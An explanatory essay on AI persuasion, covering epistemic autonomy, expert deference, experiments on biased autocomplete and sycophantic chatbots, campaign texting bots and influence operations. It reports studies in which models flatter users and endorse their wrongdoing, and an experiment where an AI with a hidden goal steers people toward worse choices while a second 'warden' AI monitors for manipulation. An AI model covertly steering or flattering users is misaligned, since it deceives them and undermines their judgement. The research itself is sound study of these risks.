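Judging persuasion by whether the persuader would willingly disclose the method can also condemn harmless behaviour. Someone who dresses smartly for an interview hopes to make a good impression and probably wouldn't want to explain this to the interviewer. Suppose a man dismisses anything written by a chatbot, and his wife copies out a chatbot's correct explanation of why he should take his blood pressure tablets. Telling him the source would ruin the argument, but only because of his prejudice. She has still deceived him about where it came from, though many people would forgive her.

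The result of the test also depends on how much the target is told. Someone on r/ChangeMyView might not mind hearing "AI helped write this", but might react differently to hearing that a model had guessed their age, ethnicity and politics from their last 100 posts and comments, and that software had then chosen the most promising of 16 replies. A deployer can pass the test by describing the method vaguely enough. To apply it fairly, they would have to disclose whatever the target would want to know, and someone trying to win has a reason to underestimate how much that is.

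## What the person argued with can lose

A campaign's bot could pass the disclosure test by telling a voter who it works for, making only true claims and letting her leave whenever she likes. She could still lose something if she comes away with a belief she hasn't really judged for herself. The risk is to her epistemic autonomy, which is philosophers' term for a person's ability to form and revise beliefs through their own judgement, including judgement about whom to trust.

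### What epistemic autonomy is

An older ideal of autonomy leaves out trust. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker describes an ideally autonomous person who "takes no one else's word for anything" and accepts only what they have found out alone. Anyone who tried to live this way couldn't be sure of their own date of birth, and Fricker thinks they would be paranoid or irrational.

Matheson and Lougheed (2021), in *Introduction: Puzzles Concerning Epistemic Autonomy*, contrast this self-reliance with accounts in which autonomous people govern their own thinking but get plenty of help. Nathan King, for example, says autonomy means thinking "for ourselves, not by ourselves". T. M. Scanlon's 1972 test lets autonomous people rely on someone else's judgement only if they are ready to give independent reasons for thinking it is likely to be correct, and to weigh it against contrary evidence. A patient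 who trusts a heart specialist because the hospital checks its doctors' qualifications passes this test, but one who trusts a stranger in a white coat on a video doesn't.

Being autonomous is different from being right. Judges keep some evidence from jurors because it is likely to mislead them, a practice philosophers call epistemic paternalism. This may lead to more accurate verdicts, but the jurors judge less for themselves because someone else has chosen what they see. Conversely, a juror can weigh all the evidence carefully and still convict an innocent person.

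Freedom of speech is also distinct from independent judgement. A voter may be free to read and say whatever she likes and still adopt the opinion of whoever spoke to her last. The campaign that sends her a bot is using its own freedom of speech. Restricting the bot might protect her judgement, but someone else would then decide which arguments she hears.

### When every claim is true

According to one argument, highly persuasive AI threatens autonomy even when it is truthful. For the voter's belief to be her own, it should depend on how she weighed the reasons, or on her judgement that the source deserves her trust. But in the contests with expert humans, the AI made about 37 claims in a conversation, five or six at a time. She can't check claims that quickly, or even consider how much each one matters, so her conclusion depends largely on which claims the AI chose and how well it presented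 them. If the other side had used the same AI, she would have moved the other way.

The conspiracy experiments only partly support that last step. Undecided people moved about equally far in either direction, but when GPT-4o had to use only accurate arguments, the side with the facts had an advantage. Requiring accuracy would help less with an ordinary policy question, such as whether to close a city centre to cars, because there are plenty of accurate arguments on both sides.

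Human advocates also choose which true things to say, so the threat from AI is a larger version of a familiar one. But hearing an advocate can improve someone's judgement, for example by giving a voter three good reasons she hadn't considered.

The argument also assumes that people accept claims before weighing them, which only some people seem to do. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue against people's views and asked for their opinion after each of its messages. About half ended only about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side on a 100-point scale. The others ended about 44 points closer. They moved mostly early on, then drifted part of the way back.

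The early jump suggests that these people changed their minds before they had time to think, and the drift back suggests that some of them reconsidered without any help. But the analysis included only 84 people. The statistical method also sorts people into groups whether or not two kinds exist, so the even split may mean little.

### The objection from expertise

People accept many things without weighing the reasons, and they are usually right to. A patient takes tablets for high blood pressure because a doctor recommends them, and a student believes an encyclopedia about the population of Peru. Believing something without weighing the evidence is therefore not in itself a loss of autonomy.

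The philosopher Linda Zagzebski goes further and argues that governing oneself well requires deferring to others. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014) summarises and defends her book on the subject. She argues that if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by adopting someone else's belief than by working it out myself, I should adopt it. Under what she calls the pre-emption thesis, the authority's belief should replace my own reasons rather than be added to them. According to *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks even thermometers and GPS systems can be authorities in this sense.

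Zagzebski takes an argument for setting aside one's own reasons completely from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, and it rests on track records. Suppose a doctor answers 90% of yes-or-no medical questions correctly, a patient answers 60% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 42 questions in every 100, and the doctor will be right on 36 of those. A patient who always follows the doctor gets 90 right. A patient who overrules the doctor on 14 of the disagreements, picked at random, gains about 2 correct answers and loses about 12, finishing with 80.

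Another philosopher, Arnon Keren, objects that believers have a third option, to suspend judgement. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgement too. An expert can say the evidence is inconclusive, and the best policy is still to follow the expert.

Her reply helps to explain why a campaign's bot isn't an authority. The bot may have far more information about traffic than a voter has, but it won't tell her that the evidence is inconclusive, because the campaign has already decided what it should conclude. A good doctor would change their advice if the patient's test results changed, whereas the bot would look for different arguments for the same advice. So the voter has no good reason to defer to the bot, and it gives her more claims than she can weigh herself.

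The objection from expertise therefore refutes the broad claim that people lose their autonomy when they rely on AI. A voter may be using her judgement well when she asks a reliable, impartial chatbot how the closure would affect traffic. But the objection doesn't justify using an AI whose deployer has chosen the conclusion it argues for.

Deference has limits even when the expert is honest. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that replacing all of one's own reasons with the expert's judgment causes problems. For instance, a patient who feels dizzy after taking a new tablet has evidence the doctor lacks, and would be foolish to ignore it.

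Many philosophers also think there is something wrong with taking moral beliefs on someone else's word, as Matheson and Lougheed explain. Zagzebski disagrees, but she accepts that people can't get moral understanding from testimony alone. A voter could adopt the right view of the death penalty from a perfectly reliable AI and still be unable to say why it is right. Many campaign issues are partly moral, so a voter can lose understanding even when her belief is correct.

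### Refusing to be argued into things

Someone who can't judge an argument or trust its source can refuse to be persuaded by it. Scott Alexander defends this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a 2013 essay he reposted on Slate Star Codex in 2019. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's theories of ancient history and thought they were obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed obviously correct too, as did the rebuttals to the rebuttals.

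He escaped by reading other crackpots. Their theories contradicted one another, but each seemed practically proven. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to believe the professors. If someone now offers him a brilliant new theory of the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but won't change his mind.

Alexander points out that this is sound reasoning about probability. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, then sounding convincing is no evidence that an argument is true. Suppose someone gives a surprising claim a 10% chance of being true, and human advocates can make a convincing case for 60% of true claims like it but only 30% of false ones. Hearing a convincing case should double the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises the probability to 18%. If an AI can make a convincing case for 90% of the true claims and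 80% of the false ones, hearing one should raise the probability only to 11%. An AI that can argue well for almost anything therefore gives people a reason to take good arguments less seriously.

Refusing to listen protects whatever a person already believes, true or false. Alexander admits that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird. If the conspiracy believers who talked to GPT-4 Turbo had followed his policy, they would have kept their false beliefs. He is also glad that some people never learn to ignore arguments. Such people are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

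The refusal can be a loss of autonomy. Matheson and Lougheed summarise an argument by Javier González de Prado that misleading someone into doubting their own competence manipulates them, because they can no longer use reasons they would otherwise have trusted. Gaslighting is his main example. Persuasive AI could produce a similar doubt without misleading anyone, since the doubt would often be justified. Suppose a woman learns that her brother's messages about their mother's care come from a chatbot, and decides to ignore any argument he sends. This protects her from clever arguments for a bad care home, but she will also ignore him when he points out that their mother has fallen twice this month.

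Alexander's policy is narrower than this. He still trusts his reasoning on most subjects, and refuses to be persuaded mainly in fields he knows little about that are notorious for deceptive arguments. Someone facing an AI-assisted argument could do much the same by listening to it but not changing their mind until they have checked it with a source they chose themselves.

### What happens to the user

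Using AI to argue can also change the user's own mind. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help. Others had a writing assistant with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. The assistant was based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

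Whenever a writer paused, the assistant suggested a continuation, which the writer could accept word by word. In early trials, GPT-3 tended to give up its assigned position when the writer argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. People who used the assistant expressed views closer to its position, both in their posts and in a survey afterwards. To test what a biased assistant could do, the researchers had made the bias strong and chosen a topic on which few people have fixed views.

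The effect also appears with more divisive topics. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants again moved towards the AI's position, and most didn't notice that the suggestions were biased.

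Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed people's views more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers think this is because people who accept the suggestions are writing the biased views themselves, and writing something can make people believe it. If so, a man who edits a chatbot's reply to his sister may convince himself as he edits. Unlike the people in these experiments, he has at least chosen which side the chatbot should take.

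Chatbots can also make people surer that they are right by flattering them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other members vote on who was in the wrong. The members had decided against the poster in all 2,000, but the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

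Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people talk to an AI about a quarrel from their own lives. For a random half, the AI was sycophantic, meaning it tended to endorse whatever they had done. On a seven-point scale, this half rated themselves about 1 point more in the right than the other half. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In a separate experiment, 804 people read about an imaginary quarrel and a single AI response, and the differences were larger, at 2 points and about 1.5.

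The experiments compared a flattering AI with a more critical one and included no group without AI, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. They also measured what people said they were willing to do, not whether they apologised. Still, someone who asks a chatbot to rule on a quarrel is hoping for an outside view, but the flattering AI mentioned the other person and their perspective less often than the critical one did. The other person may lose too, by never getting an apology they deserve.

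Left to themselves, people are unlikely to avoid AI that flatters them. Participants rated its responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. People also don't always enjoy or benefit from the AI they seek out. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes a month-long AISI trial in which 3,500 people talked to AI systems that were more or less inclined to act like a companion. Participants sought more AI companionship over time even as they enjoyed it less. Emotional conversations improved their mood briefly but brought no lasting benefit.

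### Persuasion that nobody requested

A chatbot may use persuasive techniques even when nobody has told it to take a side. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations in which a language model played the user and five AI systems answered questions based on Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and things people wanted explained. Without being told to persuade, the AI systems used at least one of 40 listed techniques in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63% of 372 popular Reddit replies to the same posts.

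This is less alarming than it sounds. The most common technique was appealing to logic, which appeared in 69% of the AI replies and 23% of the human ones. Most helpful answers give reasons, and longer replies have more room for techniques. Poungpeth and colleagues note that finding a technique in a message doesn't show that the message is persuasive, and the study had no real users whose beliefs could change.

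When instructed to be persuasive, the AI systems appealed to logic slightly more often but almost stopped encouraging users to reflect. The share of replies that encouraged reflection fell by 17.6 percentage points, to 3.7%. An AI arguing for a side may therefore look much like one explaining something, except that it is less likely to ask people what they think.

### Labels, warnings and delay

The simplest protection is to tell people they are talking to an AI. *Artificial Influence* (2023) predicted that this would solve only part of the problem, because an AI can persuade people who know it is an AI. Tomaino's experiments and the research on conspiracy beliefs support that prediction, since people who thought they were talking to an AI were no harder to persuade.

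A label can still support autonomy even if it doesn't make the AI less persuasive, because people need to know who is talking to them to decide whom to trust. But a label that named the deployer and the side it supports would be more useful than "written by AI", which leaves out this most important information. A neutral assistant and a campaign's bot would both be labeled "written by AI", although the first may deserve some deference and the second doesn't.

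General warnings don't seem to work much better. Digital Watch reports that telling people about the writing assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent their attitudes from shifting. Correcting an AI's specific false claims worked much better in the conspiracy experiments. The subjects and methods differed, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests people need to know what is wrong with an argument, not just that something might be.

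The evidence about delay is indirect. In the contests with experts, most of the AI's effect had faded months later. Few decisions can wait that long, and those results don't show how much waiting overnight would help. Slowing the AI down is a different kind of delay, but the slower, briefer AI was still as persuasive as an elite debater.

### A second AI that advises the target

A target could also have an AI of their own. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a second AI, called a warden, that reads a person's conversation with an AI as it happens and privately advises the person if it detects manipulation. The warden can't block messages or see the other AI's private reasoning, and the person can ignore its advice.

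In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions while talking to an AI. The AI had a hidden goal in two of the decisions, chosen at random, and simply helped in the other two. Half of the design included a warden. The AI with the hidden goal was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model.

| Decision | The AI's hidden goal | Drop in the AI's success rate with a warden (percentage points) |
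|---|---|---|
| Whom to hire | The weaker candidate | 19 (could be chance) |
| Which files a coding assistant may use | Access to the user's whole home directory | 39 |
| Which strategy to present to a board | The bold one, though the data suggested it might pay less | 38 |
| Which fund to invest in | A worse fund with a high broker's fee | 45 |

People made the choice the AI steered them toward 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The first figure overstates persuasion, because some people would have picked the bold strategy or the weaker candidate anyway. The 35-point difference is better evidence, and it is large given that the warden was an ordinary language model with written instructions and no special training.

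The warden also raised false alarms. When the AI was honestly trying to help, people made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often with a warden. In the hiring task, the warden too often flagged discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user. In the investment task, it sometimes treated honest advice about average returns as suspicious and encouraged people's existing worries about the worst case.

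The drop was much smaller for the honest AI than for the dishonest one, which suggests that the warden's advice helped people tell them apart. If the warden had just made people distrust everything, the two drops should have been about the same size. Wachowiak and colleagues say it is still unclear how much of the effect came from the content of the advice and how much from the alerts or from simply having a warden.

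The team also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which language models played the targets. Across 14 kinds of decision, wardens cut the success rate of AI systems with hidden goals from 34.7% to 12.3%. A warden no more capable than the simulated target cut it to 13.5%, and one as capable as the manipulating AI cut it to 10.8%. If this holds for people, they wouldn't need an AI as advanced as their opponent's. But the false alarms did more harm in the simulations, at 14.8 percentage points. Also, no single model was good at predicting what real people would do.

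A person who obeys a warden without thinking has only changed which AI they follow. On Zagzebski's account, that can be reasonable if they have grounds to think the warden is more reliable than they are. Participants tended to trust the warden, giving it 3.9 out of 5. But a warden can have biases too, perhaps against some political or religious views.

The experiment also tested an easier problem than most arguments involve, because each decision had a better answer and the AI was hiding its goal. If a campaign's bot says whom it works for and makes 37 true claims, a warden may have nothing to report. A voter would then get more help from an opponent who could tell her what the bot had left out.

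Finally, a warden has to read people's private conversations. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest reducing the privacy risk by running it on the user's own device. The user would also have to switch it on before the argument began, and a woman who thinks she is texting her brother has little reason to do that.

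## From one conversation to a population

A bot can't persuade people who never answer it. Most people ignore messages from strangers, whereas the people in the experiments had agreed to take part and earned money for it. AI's influence on a whole population therefore depends on its reach, meaning how many people it gets to listen and for how long, as well as on how well it argues. A simple formula combines the two:

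Lasting supporters gained = people contacted × share who engage × supporters gained per conversation × share of the gain that lasts

Suppose a bot messages 10,000 people about closing the city centre to cars, and 5% of them have a conversation with it. If it gains 10 supporters for every 100 conversations, and 40% of that gain lasts until the vote, it ends up with 20 extra supporters (10,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.40). It would end up with 40 if either it were twice as persuasive or 10% of people talked to it.

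The third factor counts people, so a shift on a 0–100 opinion scale can't be used directly in the formula. The factor should also describe the people who would answer the bot in practice, who may be harder or easier to persuade than paid volunteers.

### Voters during real campaigns

Most of the experiments so far were about policies. Hause Lin, a cognitive scientist at MIT, and colleagues tested whether AI could change how people felt about candidates during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that in the American experiment, before the 2024 election, a conversation of about six minutes moved support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. Even people with strong party loyalties moved. About a third of the shift, or little more than 1 point, remained weeks later.

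AI also moved voters in the Canadian and Polish experiments. The chatbots became less than half as persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence, which fits the earlier finding that much of AI's persuasiveness comes from facts. Some of the chatbots' claims were false, though, and those arguing for right-wing candidates made more false statements than those arguing for left-wing ones, although both had the same instructions to be accurate.

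The effect was much larger for a ballot measure in Massachusetts on legalising psychedelic drugs. When the chatbot argued for legalisation, support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points. People had heard about Trump for years but probably knew little about the ballot measure, so a short conversation could give them much more new information about it. A persuasive chatbot may therefore help a campaign more in a local referendum than in a presidential race.

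### The price of a conversation

Lin and colleagues paid people to talk to the chatbot, but a campaign has to find people who will. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated what that costs in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*.

The researchers first measured how well a chatbot persuades people who do talk to it. In one experiment, some people chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Each raised the share of people who agreed by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later. A second experiment compared a newer Claude with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues, and the chatbot again did no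 better.

This seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues, who found larger effects for AI than researchers usually find for advertisements. The difference may be partly because Chen and colleagues made people watch the videos and told them to pay attention. Their chatbot may also have been less persuasive than it could have been. Its instructions emphasised compassion, listening and rapport, and it typically wrote about 260 words in a whole conversation, fewer than the AI that beat the elite debaters wrote in a single reply.

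Chen and colleagues then tried three ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot, and assumed that every 100 conversations would leave 5 extra supporters after five weeks:

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per lasting supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paying people on Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
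| Video advertisement on YouTube, for comparison | $0.05 | $100 |

The chatbot's apparent cost advantage depends heavily on an assumption about the YouTube advertisement. People watch advertisements less attentively at home than in an experiment, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the advertisement's effect would remain. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, while assuming that the chatbot would lose none of its effect outside the experiment. At 14%, the advertisement would gain 0.7 supporters per 100 views and cost only about $7 per supporter. The estimates therefore show only that a chatbot could be cheaper if advertisements are very weak.

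It would also be hard to find enough people. The Meta advertisement that offered $1 reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million Americans would produce about 57,000 lasting supporters, or one for every 2,300 people who saw it. Paying every American on Prolific to chat would be more efficient, but there are only about 110,000 of them, so it would produce only 5,500 supporters.

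### One million texts

Campaigns can also text voters directly. A Republican strategist says in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that a person usually writes the first message and the AI takes over if the voter answers.

Few people answer campaign texts from AI bots. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used a bot to text voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that more than 1.1 million people received texts and just over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9%. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% of voters responded, and 10–20% of those stayed in touch with the bot for an hour or more. These figures come from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*,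 about campaigns' use of such bots before the November midterms.

Vector Political, a company that sells the technology, gave NPR higher numbers. Marty Santalucia, a partner there, said 5–10% of people respond, and 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. But he also said the company had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. Both statements could be true if each person received about five texts.

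These reply rates make it possible to estimate what a million texts would achieve. The table shows a low, a middle and a high estimate:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who each receive one text | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who reply | 0.9% | 1.7% | 10% |
| Share of those who stay for a real conversation | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Conversations | 900 | 2,550 | 20,000 |
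| Supporters gained per 100 conversations | 4 | 13 | 13 |
| Supporters gained immediately | 36 | 330 | 2,600 |
| Share of the gain that lasts | 1/3 | 5/13 | 5/13 |
| Supporters left some weeks later | 12 | 130 | 1,000 |

The low estimate uses Wisconsin's reply rate and the effect of AI on American voters' views of Trump and Harris. It counts a 4-point shift on the opinion scale as 4 more supporters per 100 conversations, which is only a rough conversion. The other estimates use the results of the college-fees experiment, so they fit a referendum better than a contest between two well-known politicians. The high estimate also uses the top of Santalucia's range for replies, though his totals suggest that a single text gets far fewer.

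All three estimates assume that people who don't have a real conversation keep their views, that people who do are as easy to persuade as paid participants, that everyone who becomes a supporter votes, and that no rival bot is texting the same people. Paid participants are probably easier to persuade. When Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, people from Meta were less persuadable or less willing to engage than people from Prolific.

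In the middle estimate, about one person in 400 has a real conversation. Even a bot that permanently won over everyone it talked to would gain no more than 2,550 supporters, so making the bot more persuasive can't make up for the people who don't answer.

The texts might also lose votes. One woman in Ohio told NPR that she received up to five political texts a day and found them "super, super annoying". If one in 3,000 of the people who didn't reply turned against the candidate, that would cancel the 330 supporters gained.

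Texting also limits what the AI can say. Tom Carroll, who runs Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin bot, told NPR that the era of the long political text is over. Convos's bots open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. Messages this short could reduce the AI's advantage, although a texting bot can still answer quickly, unlike the AI that only tied with the coached debaters.

### The missing effects

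Low reply rates are central to the sceptics' case. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion". Participants sign up to listen, may not hold their views strongly, and tend to trust the AI by default, whereas a canvasser has to get people's attention before they close the door.

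Tadepalli also argues that if AI persuasion worked in the real world, the 2026 midterms should have shown it. Campaigns spent a lot on AI-made advertisements. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, had found at least 164 of them, backed by just under $80 million in spending (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). The total had reached $137 million by mid-October (Wesleyan Media Project, *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows*, 2026). The latest figure is $187 million, more than 3,000 times what campaigns spent on such advertisements in the 2024 cycle (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

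These totals are too low, because the researchers could count only the advertisements they recognised as AI-made. They looked for press reports, AI disclaimers and images that seemed artificial. But Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclaimer. The researchers therefore probably missed some of the more realistic ones.

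Republican-affiliated groups accounted for about 90% of the AI advertisements, but Republicans did badly. Tadepalli points out that polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If the advertisements had produced a late swing that pollsters missed, the polls should have underestimated Republicans instead.

The result is weak evidence about AI persuasion. The $187 million mostly measures the price of showing videos to people. An AI-made video can't answer a viewer's objections or give more facts on request, so it has little in common with the conversations that changed minds in experiments. The AI label might also make a video less persuasive. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes research in which voters distrusted videos more when they carried an AI disclaimer, and some of those videos were real.

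Nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements, either. They might have lost by more. If an advertisement changed people's minds in September, the October polls would already have included the change, so comparing polls with results can reveal only persuasion that happened very late. Taylor's easy win in Wisconsin is equally uninformative, because she would almost certainly have won without the bot her supporters used.

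The conversations that campaigns did hold were too few to show up in a national result. In the middle estimate, a million texts immediately gain 330 supporters, or 0.03% of the people who receive them. The polling error of four points was more than a hundred times as large. So the midterms are good evidence against an enormous effect, such as AI swinging several percent of the electorate, but we can't use them to determine whether the bots were useless or worked as well as they do in experiments.

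A campaign could find out by running its own experiment. It could text voters, wait for replies, then give a random half of the people who reply the bot and send the rest a link to the campaign's website. The expected difference between the two groups is about 2 percentage points, and roughly 10,000 people in each would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Texting a random half of all voters and surveying everyone later would be much harder, because detecting a difference of 0.03 percentage points would take about 36 million people in each half. Campaigns already get enough replies to run the easier experiment, but they might not want to publish the results.

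### Covert influence operations

Governments that run covert influence operations have mostly failed to find an audience, even though they can lie more freely than an official campaign and needn't worry about annoying voters with its texts. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on those using its models scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. A later OpenAI report on attempts to influence elections in the United States, Rwanda, India and the European Union also found that none had gone viral, according to Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI*.

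A Russian campaign in Latin America that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 did better. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes it, along with an Iranian campaign that used invented journalists. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI put the Russian campaign in Category 5, the first operation it has disrupted at that level. The Iranian one placed almost 100 articles under fake names. Tadepalli relied on OpenAI's first report in calling such operations "hilariously" ineffective, so that description is out of date.

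However, AI argument had little to do with the Russian success. The Russians controlled a research centre through a fake persona called Mia Clark, and its local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published seems to have been these employees' own research. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, but mostly to write reports to their superiors.

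OpenAI also found that stories planted in established news outlets appeared to reach more people than fake social media accounts did, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Those outlets already had an audience that trusted them, which most bots lack. But reaching many people doesn't show that any of them changed their minds. The campaign operators' own claims of success are especially doubtful because they were writing for their bosses.

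Undiscovered operations may work better than the ones OpenAI has caught. OpenAI can only see what happens on its own systems, and a more careful operator can run an open model on their own computers. Careless operators are also more likely to get caught, so the known cases may make operators as a whole look less capable than they are. Members of r/ChangeMyView never noticed that the Zurich researchers' accounts were using AI.

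Tadepalli asks whether anyone has ever changed their mind after seeing an unknown account post an AI-written one-liner about export controls. But someone persuaded by a convincing fake would remember it as a good point made by a person, so not recalling such a case is weaker evidence that these posts don't work. Undetected operations aren't evidence that AI persuasion works either, since nobody has measured their effects.

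### Where small effects could matter

A few hundred votes occasionally decide an election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Because a voter who switches sides changes the margin by two, 269 switches would have reversed the result. Assuming the middle reply rate and the effect that AI had on views of Trump and Harris, a campaign would gain about 100 supporters from a million texts sent just before the vote. If all those supporters switched from the other side, the campaign would need about 2.7 million texts to reverse a result that close. A large campaign could send that many, but it would have to know in advance which state would be decisive.

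Contacting people repeatedly might also help campaigns, since Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust them, but they tested only single conversations. In other research, Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion had little effect on political views, according to the title of the research that included the basic income chats. Repeated texts also give voters more chances to get annoyed.

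The sceptics' argument about attention applies least to chatbots that people already consult. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) suggests that the midterms may be the first American elections in which meaningful numbers of voters use AI to help them decide. One voter told Claude that she wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican, from becoming mayor of Los Angeles. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member. Because she had started the conversation and explained her goal, the advice was much more likely to affect her vote than a text from a stranger.

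If 10 million voters asked a chatbot for advice and its answers gained one side one supporter per 1,000 conversations, that side would gain 10,000 supporters. By the middle estimate, a campaign would need to send about 30 million texts to gain as many. A small bias in a popular chatbot could matter more than a very persuasive campaign bot, and the developer and users might not notice it.

Campaigns don't control these chatbots, but they are trying to influence what the chatbots tell voters. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that advised campaigns to set out their candidates' positions clearly online, because chatbots draw on party platforms and campaign websites. The chatbots also often cited old YouTube interviews. A campaign that follows this advice may get its claims to voters who would have deleted its texts, through an assistant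 those voters chose to ask.

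## What happens to public debate when every side has the tool

The estimates of what a million campaign texts achieve assumed that no rival bot was texting the same voters. But if AI helps one campaign, its rivals will want it too, and much of the advantage may then cancel out.

### When both campaigns use AI

Suppose a Yes campaign and a No campaign are fighting a referendum on closing the city centre to cars, and each values winning at £100,000. Without AI, each has a 50% chance of winning, which is worth £50,000. Using AI costs £4,000. A campaign that uses it alone has a 60% chance of winning, but if both use it, their chances return to 50%. The table shows what each can expect, in thousands of pounds, with the Yes campaign first:

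| | No campaign doesn't use AI | No campaign uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yes campaign doesn't use AI | 50, 50 | 40, 56 |
| Yes campaign uses AI | 56, 40 | 46, 46 |

Whatever the No campaign does, the Yes campaign is £6,000 better off using AI. It gets £56,000 instead of £50,000 if No doesn't use AI, and £46,000 instead of £40,000 if No does. The same is true for the No campaign. So both use it, and each ends up £4,000 worse off than if neither had, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

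The result holds only if using AI costs money or annoys voters, and the total loss is less than the £10,000 that the extra chance of winning is worth. If AI did neither, both campaigns would end up where they started. If it replaced £10,000 of canvassing, both would end up £6,000 better off.

The table also leaves out the voters. A draw might help them if the two bots leave them better informed, or hurt them if they hear twice as many false claims, regardless of what it costs the two sides.

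The effects also don't have to cancel out when the two systems are equally good. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. If 70 of 100 voters favour the closure, and each bot talks only to the other side's voters and converts 48% of them, the No bot would win over about 34 of the 70 and the Yes bot about 14 of the 30. Support for the closure would fall to about 51%. The campaign that is behind gains more from the same tool because it has more people to convert. Real shifts would be far smaller, because few voters reply to bots and most of the effect fades.

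### Hearing both sides

Each conversation in those contests had only one persuader, so the contests don't show what happens when someone hears two. The AI debates about COVID-19 are closer to that situation, and in them a rival seems to reduce an AI's influence. Rahman and colleagues found that people with mainstream views changed their answer in 24% of sessions after hearing two opposed AIs, and in 38% after hearing one. For sceptics the figures were 28% and 35%, a difference that could be due to chance.

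For people with mainstream views, the cancelling was also selective. They abandoned a correct answer in 23% of sessions with one AI and 9% with two. When they started with a wrong answer and kept it, their confidence rose about twice as much with one AI as with two.

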